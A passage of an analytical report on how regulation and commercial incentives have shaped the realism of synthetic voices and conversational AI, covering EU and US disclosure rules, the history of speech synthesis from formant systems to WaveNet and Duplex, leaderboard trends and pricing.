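Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains the transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Developers must design conversational systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of systems that generate audio must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose this, with some exceptions.

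These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Cobalt in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission published guidelines on the rules in July, and a voluntary code of practice covers how to mark content.

Article 50 doesn't limit how human a voice can sound or require anyone's permission before a release. Companies may need time to add a reliable mark, but after that they can keep making the voice more realistic. The mark does little for someone answering the phone, because it is meant for software and may be inaudible. It would help mainly if phone companies or banks checked calls for it.

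The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. If ElevenLabs' turnover equalled the $600 million in annual recurring revenue it reported in September, 3% would be $18 million. The fine gives companies a good reason to add a label, but it wouldn't make them pay for fraud committed with properly labelled speech.

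### Robocalls, likeness and disclosure in the United States

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices in robocalls count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent in advance. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* is too broad in saying that the ruling made such voices illegal. The man behind the fake Biden calls later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine from the commission.

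The ruling applies to both obviously robotic and lifelike voices, so a company gains nothing by making its voice less realistic. But the ruling reduces the legal market for unsolicited sales calls, where sounding human can be especially valuable. A clinic that has patients' permission to call them can still use the most realistic voice available.

Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) pointed out that no federal law specifically prohibited making an AI copy of someone's voice without consent. The FTC had banned the impersonation of businesses and government officials. In August 2025, Consumer Reports asked it to resume work on a rule about impersonating individuals, according to Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud*. Such a rule would be more relevant to calls in which a scammer poses as someone's grandchild.

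Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives people rights over the use of their voices and can apply to companies that supply a tool mainly intended for unauthorised copying. A general voice-cloning service could argue that most of its customers have legitimate uses. Digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington target people who use a fake likeness to deceive or harm others. These state laws discourage certain uses of realistic voices but don't restrict research into making voices more realistic.

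The complaint against Speechify goes further by seeking to hold the seller responsible. It relies partly on federal law against unfair business practices, which prohibits practices that cause substantial harm when consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it. The Consumer Federation of America argues that people can't avoid being imitated by a service they have never used, and that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't protect Speechify because its own software creates the audio. If courts accepted these arguments, sellers would have to pay for some of the external cost and would have a much stronger reason to check consent.

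Since 2019, California has banned the use of undisclosed bots online to deceive people into buying something or to influence their votes. Since January 2026, it has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were human. Like Article 50, this rule applies only when a system is realistic enough to cause confusion. A company could avoid the notice by making its chatbot less humanlike, but adding the notice costs much less than making the product worse.

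### Whether labels reduce the reward for realism

A law requiring bots to identify themselves immediately could remove much of the profit from a realistic voice if buyers want it to deceive people. The best evidence is the 2019 sales experiment, in which a bot lost most of its sales when it identified itself at the start. A company that expects this result would have less reason to pay for a voice that passes for a person's.

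However, many customers want a realistic voice for other reasons. Audiobook listeners can enjoy a lively narrator even when the voice is labelled artificial, and users of companion apps already know they are talking to an AI. The recruitment experiment by Jabarian and Henkel shows that a labelled agent can be worth buying. But the agent succeeded even though applicants found its interviews less natural, so the experiment doesn't show that extra realism would have been worth the price.

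The freight experiment by Xu and colleagues is more useful because it varied both disclosure and human-like speech. Disclosure reduced responses by 11%, and filler words raised them by 5.6%. If both figures are relative changes, and fillers worked equally well with or without disclosure, a bot that disclosed and used fillers would get about 94% as many responses as one that did neither. The fillers would recover nearly half of the responses lost to disclosure. Labels could therefore give some companies more reason to make a bot sound human, even though the bot would earn less overall.

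The results of the sales and freight experiments can both be right, because disclosure removes the benefit of hiding that a speaker is a machine, but a more human way of speaking is still valuable. A disclosure rule would therefore give sellers more reason to improve conversational preference than to raise the human fooling rate.

It is too early to tell whether Article 50 has changed what companies invest in. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 in September 2026, less than two months after the rules took effect. ElevenLabs advertised v4 as its most emotive model, so it evidently still expected customers to pay for expressive speech. But both companies must have begun work on these models well before August, and they sell to many customers outside the European Union.

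## How commercial demand shaped earlier speech and language products

Companies were selling synthetic speech by about 1980, but their voices remained plainly artificial for the next 35 years. Their customers throughout that period included telephone companies, carmakers and blind people who used screen readers. The long delay suggests that customers' money alone was not enough to produce realistic voices.

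### Synthetic voices before 2016

Many early products used formant synthesis, which imitates how the throat and mouth shape sound. The resonances of the throat and mouth, called formants, strengthen certain frequencies, and listeners tell vowels apart mainly by the lowest two formants. In a typical man's voice, these are at about 270 and 2,290 hertz for "ee", and 730 and 1,090 hertz for "ah". A formant synthesiser produces a buzz for voiced sounds, or a hiss for sounds such as "s", and passes it through filters tuned to the right frequencies. Written rules change the tuning from one sound to the next. The mid-1980s product DECtalk used rules that Dennis Klatt had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

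These voices were clear but robotic, mainly because nobody knew good enough rules. In 1973 John Holmes adjusted a formant synthesiser by hand until it copied recorded speech almost perfectly, which showed that the synthesiser could produce a lifelike sentence. But no one could write rules that did as well for unrecorded sentences. A company could hire more linguists, but they could only write rules for details they had noticed and could describe. Many blind users valued formant voices anyway, because these voices stay intelligible at several times normal speaking speed.

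Concatenative synthesis avoids such rules by reusing human speech. An actor records many hours of sentences, and engineers cut the recordings into small pieces. In unit selection, the most successful version, software looks for the sequence of pieces with the lowest total penalty. The penalty rises with each piece that differs from the sound the sentence needs and with each rough join.

More recordings helped, but they could never cover every combination of sounds. English has about 40 distinct sounds, which gives 1,600 possible pairs. Each pair also changes slightly with the sounds before and after it, which gives 2.56 million combinations. Many of these never occur in English, but the rest vary further with stress, pitch and position in the sentence. Thirty hours of speech at 12 sounds a second contains only about 1.3 million sounds, most of them repeats of common combinations. According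 to Acoustics Today (2022), the best general-purpose voices needed tens of hours of speech and many more hours in the studio, and it was still easy to find words that sounded wrong.

Each new speaking style also needed its own recordings. Black (2003) describes an actor who recorded 120 shouted sentences and then struggled to speak normally for two days. Some systems could build new pieces of speech from old ones, but Black points out in *Perfect synthesis for all of the people all of the time* (2002) that even these depended on the recorded examples. He also warns that a few good clips could easily convince non-experts that speech synthesis was a solved problem.

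*Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (King, 2014) reviews ten years of listening tests from the Blizzard Challenge, an annual comparison that began in 2005. In each challenge, 10 to 20 groups built voices from the same recordings, and typically more than 500 listeners judged the results. Listeners rated a system that joined recordings, a method called unit selection, as the most natural every year. Statistical systems, which generated speech from a learned model, were easier to understand but sounded less natural. King concluded that a company with time, money and good engineers should choose unit selection every time, provided it didn't need control, expressiveness or many voices.

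This advice made commercial sense, but it directed money towards a method that could not reach full realism. Amazon bought Ivona, a little-known Polish company whose unit-selection system had done outstandingly well in the challenge. An established product can also discourage experiments that might replace it. King also complained that large companies had become reluctant to take part because their managers would approve an entry only if it was sure to win.

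Memory was another constraint in cars. *Mixed Unit Selection* (Sorin, 2015) reports that IBM's voices for Honda cars took up 10 to 20 megabytes. Thirty hours of uncompressed speech at 16,000 measurements a second would have needed about 3.5 gigabytes.

Customers who wanted a human voice could often use recordings instead of synthesis. National Academies' *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* (1994) notes that most commercial applications had played recorded messages or chosen from a small set, such as telephone numbers. A bank with 200 menu prompts could pay an actor to read all of them. Voice actors therefore met some of the demand for realism without any of that money funding research, so the period doesn't show what a much larger research budget would have achieved.

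### How WaveNet reached Google Assistant

Google DeepMind's researchers generated speech without following written rules or joining recorded pieces. A digital recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave, called samples. The neural network described in *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) estimates the probability of each of 256 possible values for the next sample, based on the samples before it. It picks a value, adds it to the list and repeats this 16,000 times for each second of speech. The researchers took the idea from networks that generated images and text, so commercial demand for synthetic voices had little to do with the breakthrough.

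WaveNet learned from the same 24.6 hours of recordings that Google had used to build its existing American voice, so the improvement came from a new method, not more recordings. The table gives mean opinion scores from the 2016 paper, Google's product launch a year later and a December 2017 paper on Tacotron 2, WaveNet's successor.

| American English voice | September 2016 | October 2017 | December 2017 |
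|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 3.67 | not reported | 3.49 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 4.19 (best older voice) | 4.17 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.35 | 4.34 |
| Tacotron 2 | not tested | not tested | 4.53 |
| Human recording | 4.55 | 4.67 | 4.58 |

In the first test, WaveNet halved the gap between the best machine voice and a person, from 0.69 to 0.34 points, and in Mandarin it cut the gap from 0.42 to 0.13. The columns aren't directly comparable, because two concatenative voices that Google built from the same American recordings scored 0.69 points below a person in one test and 0.42 below in another.

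The 2016 version of WaveNet was too slow for Google to sell, because it had to finish each sample before starting the next. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a speed of 172 samples a second on a powerful graphics chip. A later version used 24,000 samples for each second of speech, which would have taken about two minutes and 20 seconds to generate at that speed. An earlier attempt at a real-time WaveNet used a much smaller network and sounded far worse.

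To solve this, the researchers trained a second network, the student, to turn random noise into a whole stretch of speech at once. The original network, the teacher, scored how probable the student's speech was, and training adjusted the student until its output matched what the teacher would have produced. The researchers also added penalties because the student could otherwise produce whispered speech. The student generated more than 500,000 samples a second, and listeners rated speech from both networks at 4.41.

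That is a speed-up of about 2,900 times. Van den Oord and Walters (2017), in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*, put it at 1,000 times, with 50 milliseconds of computing for each second of speech. Google DeepMind has since written that early versions took hours to produce one second, which would imply a speed-up of more than 70,000 times. The figure depends on which early version is used as the baseline, but in all three accounts the voice went from far too slow for conversation to fast enough.

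WaveNet entered Google Assistant on 4 October 2017, about 13 months after the first paper. Google paid for both the discovery and the engineering, but the prospect of a product mainly affected the engineering. Google was still improving its old method when WaveNet appeared in September 2016. *Recent Advances in Google Real-time HMM-driven Unit Selection Synthesizer*, which Google's speech engineers presented that month, concentrated on speed, larger databases and quicker production of new voices.

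At launch, WaveNet closed only about a third of the gap between the best older voice and a human recording. It improved voices more where Google had fewer recordings. A voice trained on 65 hours of speech gained 0.16 points over its predecessor, while one trained on nine hours gained 0.55. For a company that wanted dozens of voices, needing less studio time may have mattered as much as the better sound.

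### Tacotron 2 and Google Duplex

WaveNet still needed other software to work out the pronunciation and timing of each word, and specialists had to build that software for every language. Tacotron 2, also from Google, learned this step from recordings and their transcripts. One network turned letters into a spectrogram, a description of the strength of each frequency band at each moment, and a modified WaveNet turned the spectrogram into sound.

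In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) reported a score only 0.06 points below that of professional recordings. But when listeners compared the two directly, they preferred the human by an average of 0.27 on a scale from −3 to 3. The test sentences also shared phrases with the training data. On news headlines the score fell to 4.15, and the researchers judged that 23 of a separate set of 100 sentences had unnatural rhythm, emphasis or pitch. In Google's announcement, *Tacotron 2*, Shen and Pang (2017) added that the system couldn't yet run in real time or be directed to sound happy or sad.

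Less than five months later, on 8 May 2018, Google publicly demonstrated the technology in Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain in *Google Duplex* that the system combined speech assembled from recordings with speech generated using Tacotron and WaveNet, and added sounds such as "hmm" and "uh". The added sounds covered joins between very different pieces of speech and filled the time while the system was working. Duplex could answer a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second, but the engineers sometimes added a delay after a complicated sentence because an instant reply felt unnatural.

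Duplex sounded human partly because Google had trained it to converse on only a few tasks. It passed unusual cases to a human operator. Its voice was ready for commercial use before it could reliably handle conversations on its own. In 2019, a year after the demonstration, Google told The New York Times that people made about a quarter of the calls from the start and intervened in about 15% of the others, which means people took part in roughly 36% of calls.

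The realism also caused a dispute. The people called in the demonstration didn't appear to know that they were talking to a machine, and the technology critic Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrifying", as TechSpot reported. Three days after the announcement, Meyer (2018) wrote in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that Google had been late to recognise the problem. Google's original post had described transparency as important but hadn't settled how to provide it. The company now promised to build disclosure into the product, according to Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*. By late June reporters could try a version that identified itself at the start of the call, and SiliconANGLE (2018) wrote that they confirmed the technology worked. Google had changed the opening words of the call within seven weeks because of public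 criticism, but it had not made the voice less human.

### Neural voices for other companies

Google published its methods, and rivals adopted similar ones fairly quickly. In 2017 *Deep Voice*, by Arık, Chrzanowski and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, described a real-time system made entirely of neural networks. The large cloud providers then began selling neural voices to any developer.

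| Product | Neural voices available | Months after the WaveNet paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | October 2017 | 13 |
| Google Cloud Text-to-Speech | March 2018 | 18 |
| Microsoft Azure (preview) | September 2018 | 24 |
| Amazon Polly | July 2019 | 34 |

Competition also reduced the price over time. Google first charged other companies $16 per million characters for WaveNet voices, four times as much as for its older ones, and by November 2026 it charged $4. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run neural networks and didn't sell voices, also helped the technology spread by publishing code for a version of Tacotron 2 that ran four times faster than real time. Developers who used the code were potential customers for more chips.

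### Alexa, a popular product that lost money

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, attracted many users but earned little from them. Amazon released the first Echo speaker in November 2014, and Fortune (2024) quotes the company as saying there were over half a billion Alexa devices. McGraw Hill's *Amazon's Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022) explains that Amazon sold the Echo at cost, hoping people would use it to buy other things. Most users asked for little more than music, the weather and timers.

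Accounts of the losses vary. Fortune (2022) cites internal documents showing that the devices division had lost more than $5 billion a year. The total from 2017 to 2021 was over $25 billion, but Thurrott's *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business* lists Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells among the products included. McGraw Hill repeats employees' claims that Alexa alone could lose $10 billion in 2022. That may be too high, since it would be twice the whole division's average annual loss from 2017 to 2021.

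Amazon kept spending because it expected its Echo devices to make money. According to GeekWire, internal figures overstated the devices' contribution by crediting them with sales elsewhere in the company. The expectation of revenue supported a large research effort for years, but Amazon froze hiring in the Echo unit in 2019 and made large cuts to the division in 2022.

Amazon's spending on Alexa made synthetic speech much more widely used but only modestly expanded what people did with it. A former senior employee quoted by Thurrott worried that "we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer". Alexa's voice improved during these years, as neural methods replaced spliced recordings, but sounding more human didn't make it more useful as a timer. It still couldn't understand and carry out more complicated requests. In February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, Amazon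 announced Alexa+, a version built on modern language models and priced at $19.99 a month for people without a Prime membership.

### ElevenLabs and GPT-4o

Unlike Amazon's devices division, which had been losing about $5 billion a year, ElevenLabs had no larger business to cover its losses. In January 2023, it opened its text-to-speech system to the public and announced $2 million in funding. Others had already shown that the methods behind language models also worked for speech. In 2022, the programmer James Betker released Tortoise, a free system he had trained on his own computers, and that September Google described AudioLM, which predicts audio tokens. ElevenLabs has published little about its first models, so it's unclear how much they drew on this research.

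ElevenLabs' main contribution was to put realistic speech and voice cloning on sale. In the same month, Microsoft described VALL-E, which could copy a voice from three seconds of audio, but did not release it. Microsoft had far more money and an equally impressive laboratory result, but ElevenLabs had nothing else to sell. Within days of the hurried release, people were using ElevenLabs' cloning tool to make celebrities appear to say offensive things, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers.

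OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that rivalry can speed up a demonstration more easily than a product release. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode used a chain of separate models, with Voice Engine producing the speech, and its delay with GPT-4 averaged 5.4 seconds, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. GPT-4o processed audio directly and responded in an average of 0.32 seconds, about 17 times faster. OpenAI demonstrated it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

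OpenAI had promised to start testing the new voice with subscribers within weeks. It then postponed the first test from June to the end of July, saying it needed to improve the model's refusals and prepare to serve millions of people. Most paying users got access in late September, more than four months after the demonstration. OpenAI also withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's existing voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her.

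Kyutai, a much smaller group, was the first to offer the public a full-duplex system. The donation-funded non-profit laboratory in Paris let anyone talk to its Moshi model in early July, after eight people had developed it in six months. Moshi was far less capable in conversation than GPT-4o, but developing a full-duplex system did not require a company with products to sell.

### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

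ChatGPT combined existing research. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI had described how to use human ratings to train a model to follow instructions in January 2022, and the model underlying ChatGPT finished its main training early that year. OpenAI, whose largest backer was Microsoft, released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022.

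The response to ChatGPT shows how long companies can hold back a finished technology when they have no commercial reason to release it. Google announced LaMDA, its own conversational model, in May 2021 and kept it from general use for 18 months. Google had a profitable search business to protect, much like the monopolist in Arrow's argument. After ChatGPT's release, Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public in less than four months. Anthropic also held back an early version of Claude in 2022, then released Claude in March 2023.

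Rushing caused mistakes here too. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The fall probably reflected wider doubts about whether Google could compete, but it also showed managers how closely investors were watching.

Spending changed more slowly than release dates. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google merged its two main AI laboratories that April. But Alphabet's capital spending, which covers data centres, equipment and offices, rose only from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, before rising 63% to $52.5 billion in 2024. Companies could release an existing model within months, but new data centres took years to plan and build.

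The race also made developers more secretive. Google had explained WaveNet and Tacotron 2 in enough detail for other companies to build on them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, design and training data out of its technical report, citing competition as well as safety. Companies released products sooner after ChatGPT, but their methods became harder for rivals and universities to copy.

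## How fast realism has improved and what the incentives imply for its pace

Artificial Analysis still tests some old voices alongside new ones, which makes its Speech Arena the longest record of commercial progress on a single scale. The table lists every model on Artificial Analysis' provider-voice board in August 2026 that outscored all earlier releases on the board.

| Release date | Model | Company | Score |
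|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | WaveNet | Google | 902 |
| September 2018 | Azure Neural | Microsoft | 1,026 |
| February 2023 | Studio | Google | 1,070 |
| August 2023 | Multilingual v2 | ElevenLabs | 1,097 |
| November 2023 | TTS-1 HD | OpenAI | 1,102 |
| March 2025 | Speech-02-HD | MiniMax | 1,109 |
| October 2025 | Speech 2.6 HD | MiniMax | 1,132 |
| January 2026 | Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | Inworld | 1,196 |
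| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Google | 1,212 |
| July 2026 | Simba 3.2 | Speechify | 1,229 |

The best score rose by 200 points between WaveNet and TTS-1 HD, or about 28 a year. Over the next two years it rose by only 30 points, about 16 a year, and then by 97 in nine months. At 16 points a year, listeners would choose this year's best voice over last year's in 52% of comparisons, a difference few customers would notice. If the pace of 2026 lasted a full year, they would choose the newer voice in 68%.

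Sampling error can't explain the acceleration. Each of these scores has a margin of error of 12 to 16 points, so the true gain was probably between 13 and 47 points in the two slow years and between 77 and 117 in the nine fast months.

### Weaknesses in the record

Artificial Analysis' August table exaggerates the acceleration because Inworld's TTS 1 Max had disappeared from the board by then. The model ranked first on 7 November 2025, according to Modular, and scored 1,165 in spring 2026. The spring and August scores are comparable because four other models appear on both versions of the board with the same average score. With TTS 1 Max included, the best score rose by about 32 points a year in the two years after TTS-1 HD and then at a rate of 96 a year. The pace therefore tripled, but it appears to have risen eightfold if only the August table is used.

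The early dates are also unreliable. Artificial Analysis generates a model's clips once, when the model enters the arena, so the clips show how the service sounded then, not at its release. WaveNet is dated by its research paper, which came out 18 months before Google sold the voices to other companies. Azure Neural is dated 2018, yet it scored about 145 points higher than Amazon's neural voices from 2019 and Google's Neural2 voices from 2022. Microsoft probably improved its voices later without renaming the product. If so, much of the gain that appears between 2016 and 2018 came after 2018. Recent entries have less of this problem, because Artificial Analysis now lists a major update as a new model and collects new votes for it.

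Small score differences mean little, even among recent models. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* shows Alibaba's model two points ahead of Simba 3.2, but by August Alibaba's model was two points behind. The score of Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max fell from 1,208 in spring to 1,196 in August, although its clips had not changed.

Median scores are less affected by these problems because they don't depend on one leading model. The August board included ten models from 2024, 28 from 2025 and 37 from the first seven months of 2026, with median scores of 1,034, 1,043 and 1,123. More attempts would raise the best score even without any progress, since the best of 37 models tends to beat the best of ten, but they wouldn't by themselves raise the median. The median 2026 voice also scored higher than the best voice released in 2024. Artificial Analysis prefers popular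 and competitive models, so these medians don't describe every voice on sale, but its selection would have had to become much stricter in 2026 to produce such a large rise.

The record rose again within weeks. Pinggy's *Best Open Source Self-Hosted Text-to-Speech Models in 2026* (2026), a software company's guide, lists Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 at 1,283 in late August. The scores Pinggy copied are about four points higher than the earlier ones for the same models. After adjusting for this, Sonic 3.6 was roughly 50 points ahead of Simba 3.2. Its score had slipped to 1,273 by late September, shortly before ElevenLabs reported that Eleven v4 ranked first.

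The leaderboard has no human entry, so these scores don't measure how far the systems are from a human voice. The gap was still large in the customer-service test by Girard and colleagues, where listeners picked the average system as the more human voice only 19% of the time.

Baroudi and colleagues provide the closest thing to a record of human-likeness. They tested open models of different ages on the same meeting recordings. Listeners mistook clones for the real recording in 6% of pairs for XTTS-v2 (November 2023), 9% for Chatterbox (May 2025), and 27% or 36% for Qwen3-TTS (January 2026), depending on the cloning method. Only three people took part, but their answers follow the same pattern as the arena's scores, with little change until 2025 and a large gain soon afterwards.

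### The price of a fixed quality

Realistic speech can become more common if the price of a given quality falls, even if the best voice doesn't improve. One way to measure that price is to find the cheapest model that reaches a chosen minimum score. The table uses prices per million characters from the August board.

| Minimum score | First model to reach it | Price | Cheapest model by July 2026 | Price | Time between releases |
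|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | Google Studio | $160 | Kokoro | $0.65 | 23 months |
| 1,100 | OpenAI TTS-1 HD | $30 | Speechify Simba 3.2 | $10 | 32 months |
| 1,190 | Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | $26 | Speechify Simba 3.2 | $10 | 6 months |

An hour of speech at the lowest of these quality levels cost about $7.92 with Studio and now costs about three cents with Kokoro. The price at the middle level fell by about a third a year. No steady rate fits all three levels, because prices fell whenever a company with a much cheaper product reached the required quality.

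The largest price fall is due to Kokoro, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor, with a licence that lets any company sell speech made with it. Hosting companies can therefore compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. At the higher levels, customers still depend on sellers who own their models, whose prices include a profit and some of the cost of research. A similar fall at the 1,190 level would probably require a free model of that quality with a licence that allows commercial use.

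These prices are from August 2026, not from release, so they don't show earlier cuts such as Inworld's that summer. Some may also be out of date. Artificial Analysis listed WaveNet at $16, but Google's own price list had it at $4 three months later.

### Other kinds of speech

The arena's rapid gains are for short English texts read in American and British accents. Progress in live conversation is harder to track. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, a live-conversation model released in May 2026, scored 1,062 when it read the arena's texts aloud, slightly below Google's Studio voices from 2023. It also cost $191.60 per million characters by Artificial Analysis' estimate, about 19 times as much as Simba 3.2. The score is weak evidence of how well the model converses, but it suggests that live systems sound years behind the best reading voices.

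Baroudi and colleagues measured how much the type of speech affects voice cloning. They tested four open systems, one of them in two configurations, on recordings of audiobooks, meetings, acted emotional scenes and air-traffic-control radio. Software scored each clone out of 100 for how closely it matched the real recording in voice, timing, pitch and clarity.

| Type of recording | Average score | Best system's score |
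|---|---|---|
| Audiobook reading | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| Meetings | 34.2 | 40.9 |
| Acted emotional dialogue | 23.1 | 30.3 |
| Air-traffic-control radio | 18.5 | 22.4 |

The type of recording explained 63% of the variation in scores, while the choice of system explained only 15%. A company that buys a model for emotional dialogue after reading about its human-level narration could be badly disappointed. The scores are much less useful for choosing between systems. For example, XTTS-v2 had the highest score on meetings, but its clones rarely fooled the listeners.

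Qwen3-TTS was also sensitive to transcript errors, a weakness that clean test recordings can hide. One of its two cloning methods uses a recorded sample of the speaker's voice and a transcript of that sample. When the researchers changed one word in the transcript without changing the audio, the share of clips that seemed to contain repeated, skipped or invented words rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. Their timing-based check flags too many clips, but they applied it equally to both conditions. The method that needs no transcript avoids this problem, and its clones fooled listeners at least as often. Customers who make their own recordings will often have short samples and imperfect transcripts, so their results may be worse than what researchers get.

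### Other languages

Sellers now advertise wide language coverage. ElevenLabs offers more than 90 languages in Eleven v4, and Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that a voice recorded in one language can now speak another with a native accent. According to Deutscher, the better of Google's September models covers 130 languages and the cheaper one covers 101. These numbers count the languages a model accepts and don't measure how human it sounds in them. Pinggy found that the developer of Breeze TTS 2 advertised 50 languages while the model's documentation listed only English and Chinese.

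Synthetic speech quality is probably lower in most languages than in English. *CVSS-X* (2026) describes a collection of translated speech in 28 languages, all generated by one multilingual model, OmniVoice. The collection scored 3.55 out of 5 on UTMOS, a program that predicts human ratings of speech, compared with 4.43 for an older collection made with an English-only system. The averages for language families were all between 3.48 and 3.62, so a few languages with very low scores don't explain the gap.

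The scoring program itself may explain part of it. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), which covers 37 languages with few recordings, treats the scores of UTMOS's successor as relative because that program was trained mainly on recordings of English read aloud. The study therefore also had three native speakers in each of ten languages rate the voices. Such panels are slow and expensive to run, which is one reason progress outside English is harder to measure.

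The ability to clone voices has spread further than the evidence that clones sound human. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) compares a free model with products from MiniMax, ElevenLabs and others in 24 languages. VoxCPM2 scored highest in 22 of them on an automatic measure of speaker similarity. However, on the meeting recordings that Baroudi and colleagues used, the system that scored highest on such measures was the least convincing to listeners. VoxCPM2's result is good evidence that a free model can copy the character of a voice in many languages, but it doesn't show that native speakers would mistake the copy for a person.

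Better records are beginning to appear. Artificial Analysis now runs blind votes in nine languages besides English and requires voters to be native speakers. Hugging Face launched its Open TTS Leaderboard on 30 September 2026 with a focus on free and multilingual models. Both are too new to show a rate of improvement.

### Free models and their licences

Free models also improved sharply in August, when BreezeBlue released the weights of Breeze TTS 2. Pinggy reports a score of 1,215, which is 68 points behind Sonic 3.6. In July, the best free model had been 118 points behind the leader. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had reached about the same score as Breeze TTS 2 in April, so the free model was roughly four months behind the best paid ones.

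Businesses can't use it freely, though. Hugging Face's *Breeze TTS 2* (2026) states that the weights, and any speech generated with them, are for research and non-commercial use only. The best model that a company could use in a product without further permission was Step Audio EditX, which scored 1,102. Listeners would choose Sonic 3.6 over it about 74% of the time. Step Audio EditX scored about the same as TTS-1 HD, so a company that wanted a free voice in August 2026 had to accept roughly the quality of the best paid voices of late 2023.

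Some of Breeze TTS 2's lead over other free models also comes from its choice of speakers. When every model clones the same voices, it scores 1,002, level with two older free models, while Sonic 3.6 scores 1,120, and the gap between free and paid models is 110 points. Free models are therefore much closer to the leaders for customers who can use a ready-made voice than for those who need a particular person's voice cloned.

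### Capability and conversation in language models

In language models, general capability has grown much faster than the ability to pass for a person. In 2025 the evaluation group METR measured capability by the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it more than tripled each year.

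Jones and Bergen's Turing tests show no comparable improvement. GPT-5 came out 13 months after Llama 3.1 405B, long enough for METR's measure to more than triple, but its win rate in the 15-minute conversations was only three percentage points higher. Persona instructions made a much larger difference to GPT-4.5, equivalent to about 270 Elo points.

The test also has little room left to measure progress, because the best models are already at or above parity. It would be more useful to track how long a model can talk before interrogators reliably identify it. Such a test would reward memory and consistency, which depend more on capability than five minutes of small talk does.

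Leading models also score almost the same on user preference in ordinary conversation. In mid-November 2026, IT之家 reported a gap of only four points between the top two on Arena, both from Google. In October, Artificial Analysis announced AA-PersonalityBench, in which a panel of language models compares answers on 30 personality traits. Developers can use it to compete on manner separately from capability. They could make a model sound more like a particular kind of person, or give it a pleasant style that is clearly not human.

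### Why steady spending produces jumps

A company's best voice improves in steps, even though commercial incentives act continuously. Spending more on an existing design brings diminishing returns, so large gains tend to come from new designs, which companies can't discover on a schedule.

Suppose a company pays for four research projects a year and each has a one-in-four chance of producing a better design. It will average one success a year but have none in 32% of years and at least two in 26%. If ten companies do the same independently, a year without any success is almost impossible. The best voice on the market will therefore improve more steadily than any one company's best voice.

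ElevenLabs' history shows how long a pause in realism gains can last. Its Multilingual v2, dated August 2023, scored 1,097, and its next model to score clearly higher, Eleven v3, is dated February 2026. By then the company's ARR was more than $300 million. The Turbo and Flash models it released in between were faster but sounded no better to the arena's listeners, so for much of that time the improvement customers paid for was speed.

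Cartesia made a similar gain in less time. Its Sonic 3, released in October 2025, scored 1,071, and Sonic 3.5 scored 1,202 seven months later. Compare the Cloud's *Sonic-3.6 takes both Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard positions for Cartesia* reports that the company attributes its next model, Sonic 3.6, to a new architecture it began developing at the start of 2026. Cartesia also says that listeners preferred Sonic 3.6 to its nearest competitor in 92% of English comparisons. That win rate would correspond to a lead of more than 400 Elo points, but the arena's scores imply a win rate of about 57% against Simba 3.2. The company's test must therefore have been much more favourable to its own model.

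Discoveries are not independent in practice, because companies read the same research, hire from each other and can hear that a rival has solved a problem. Shared methods would help many developers at about the same time, which fits the rise in the median score in 2026. A short run of rapid progress is also a poor basis for a long forecast, because the gains from a shared method slow once everyone has adopted it.

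### Why gains in short clips should flatten

Tests of whether a voice passes for a person will show smaller and smaller gains near the human level, even if developers keep improving the voices at the same rate. The table shows the effect of repeatedly halving *d*, the difference between person and machine in standard deviations. It uses the bell-curve model from the earlier comparison of listening tests, under the assumption that listeners accept 71% of human recordings as human.

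| Remaining difference (*d*) | Machine clips taken for human | Pairs in which listeners pick the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 8% |
| 1 | 33% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 43% |
| 0.125 | 67% | 46% |
| 0 | 71% | 50% |

The first halving raises the fooling rate by about 25 percentage points and the fourth by only five. A buyer who heard single clips would find the last improvements almost worthless.

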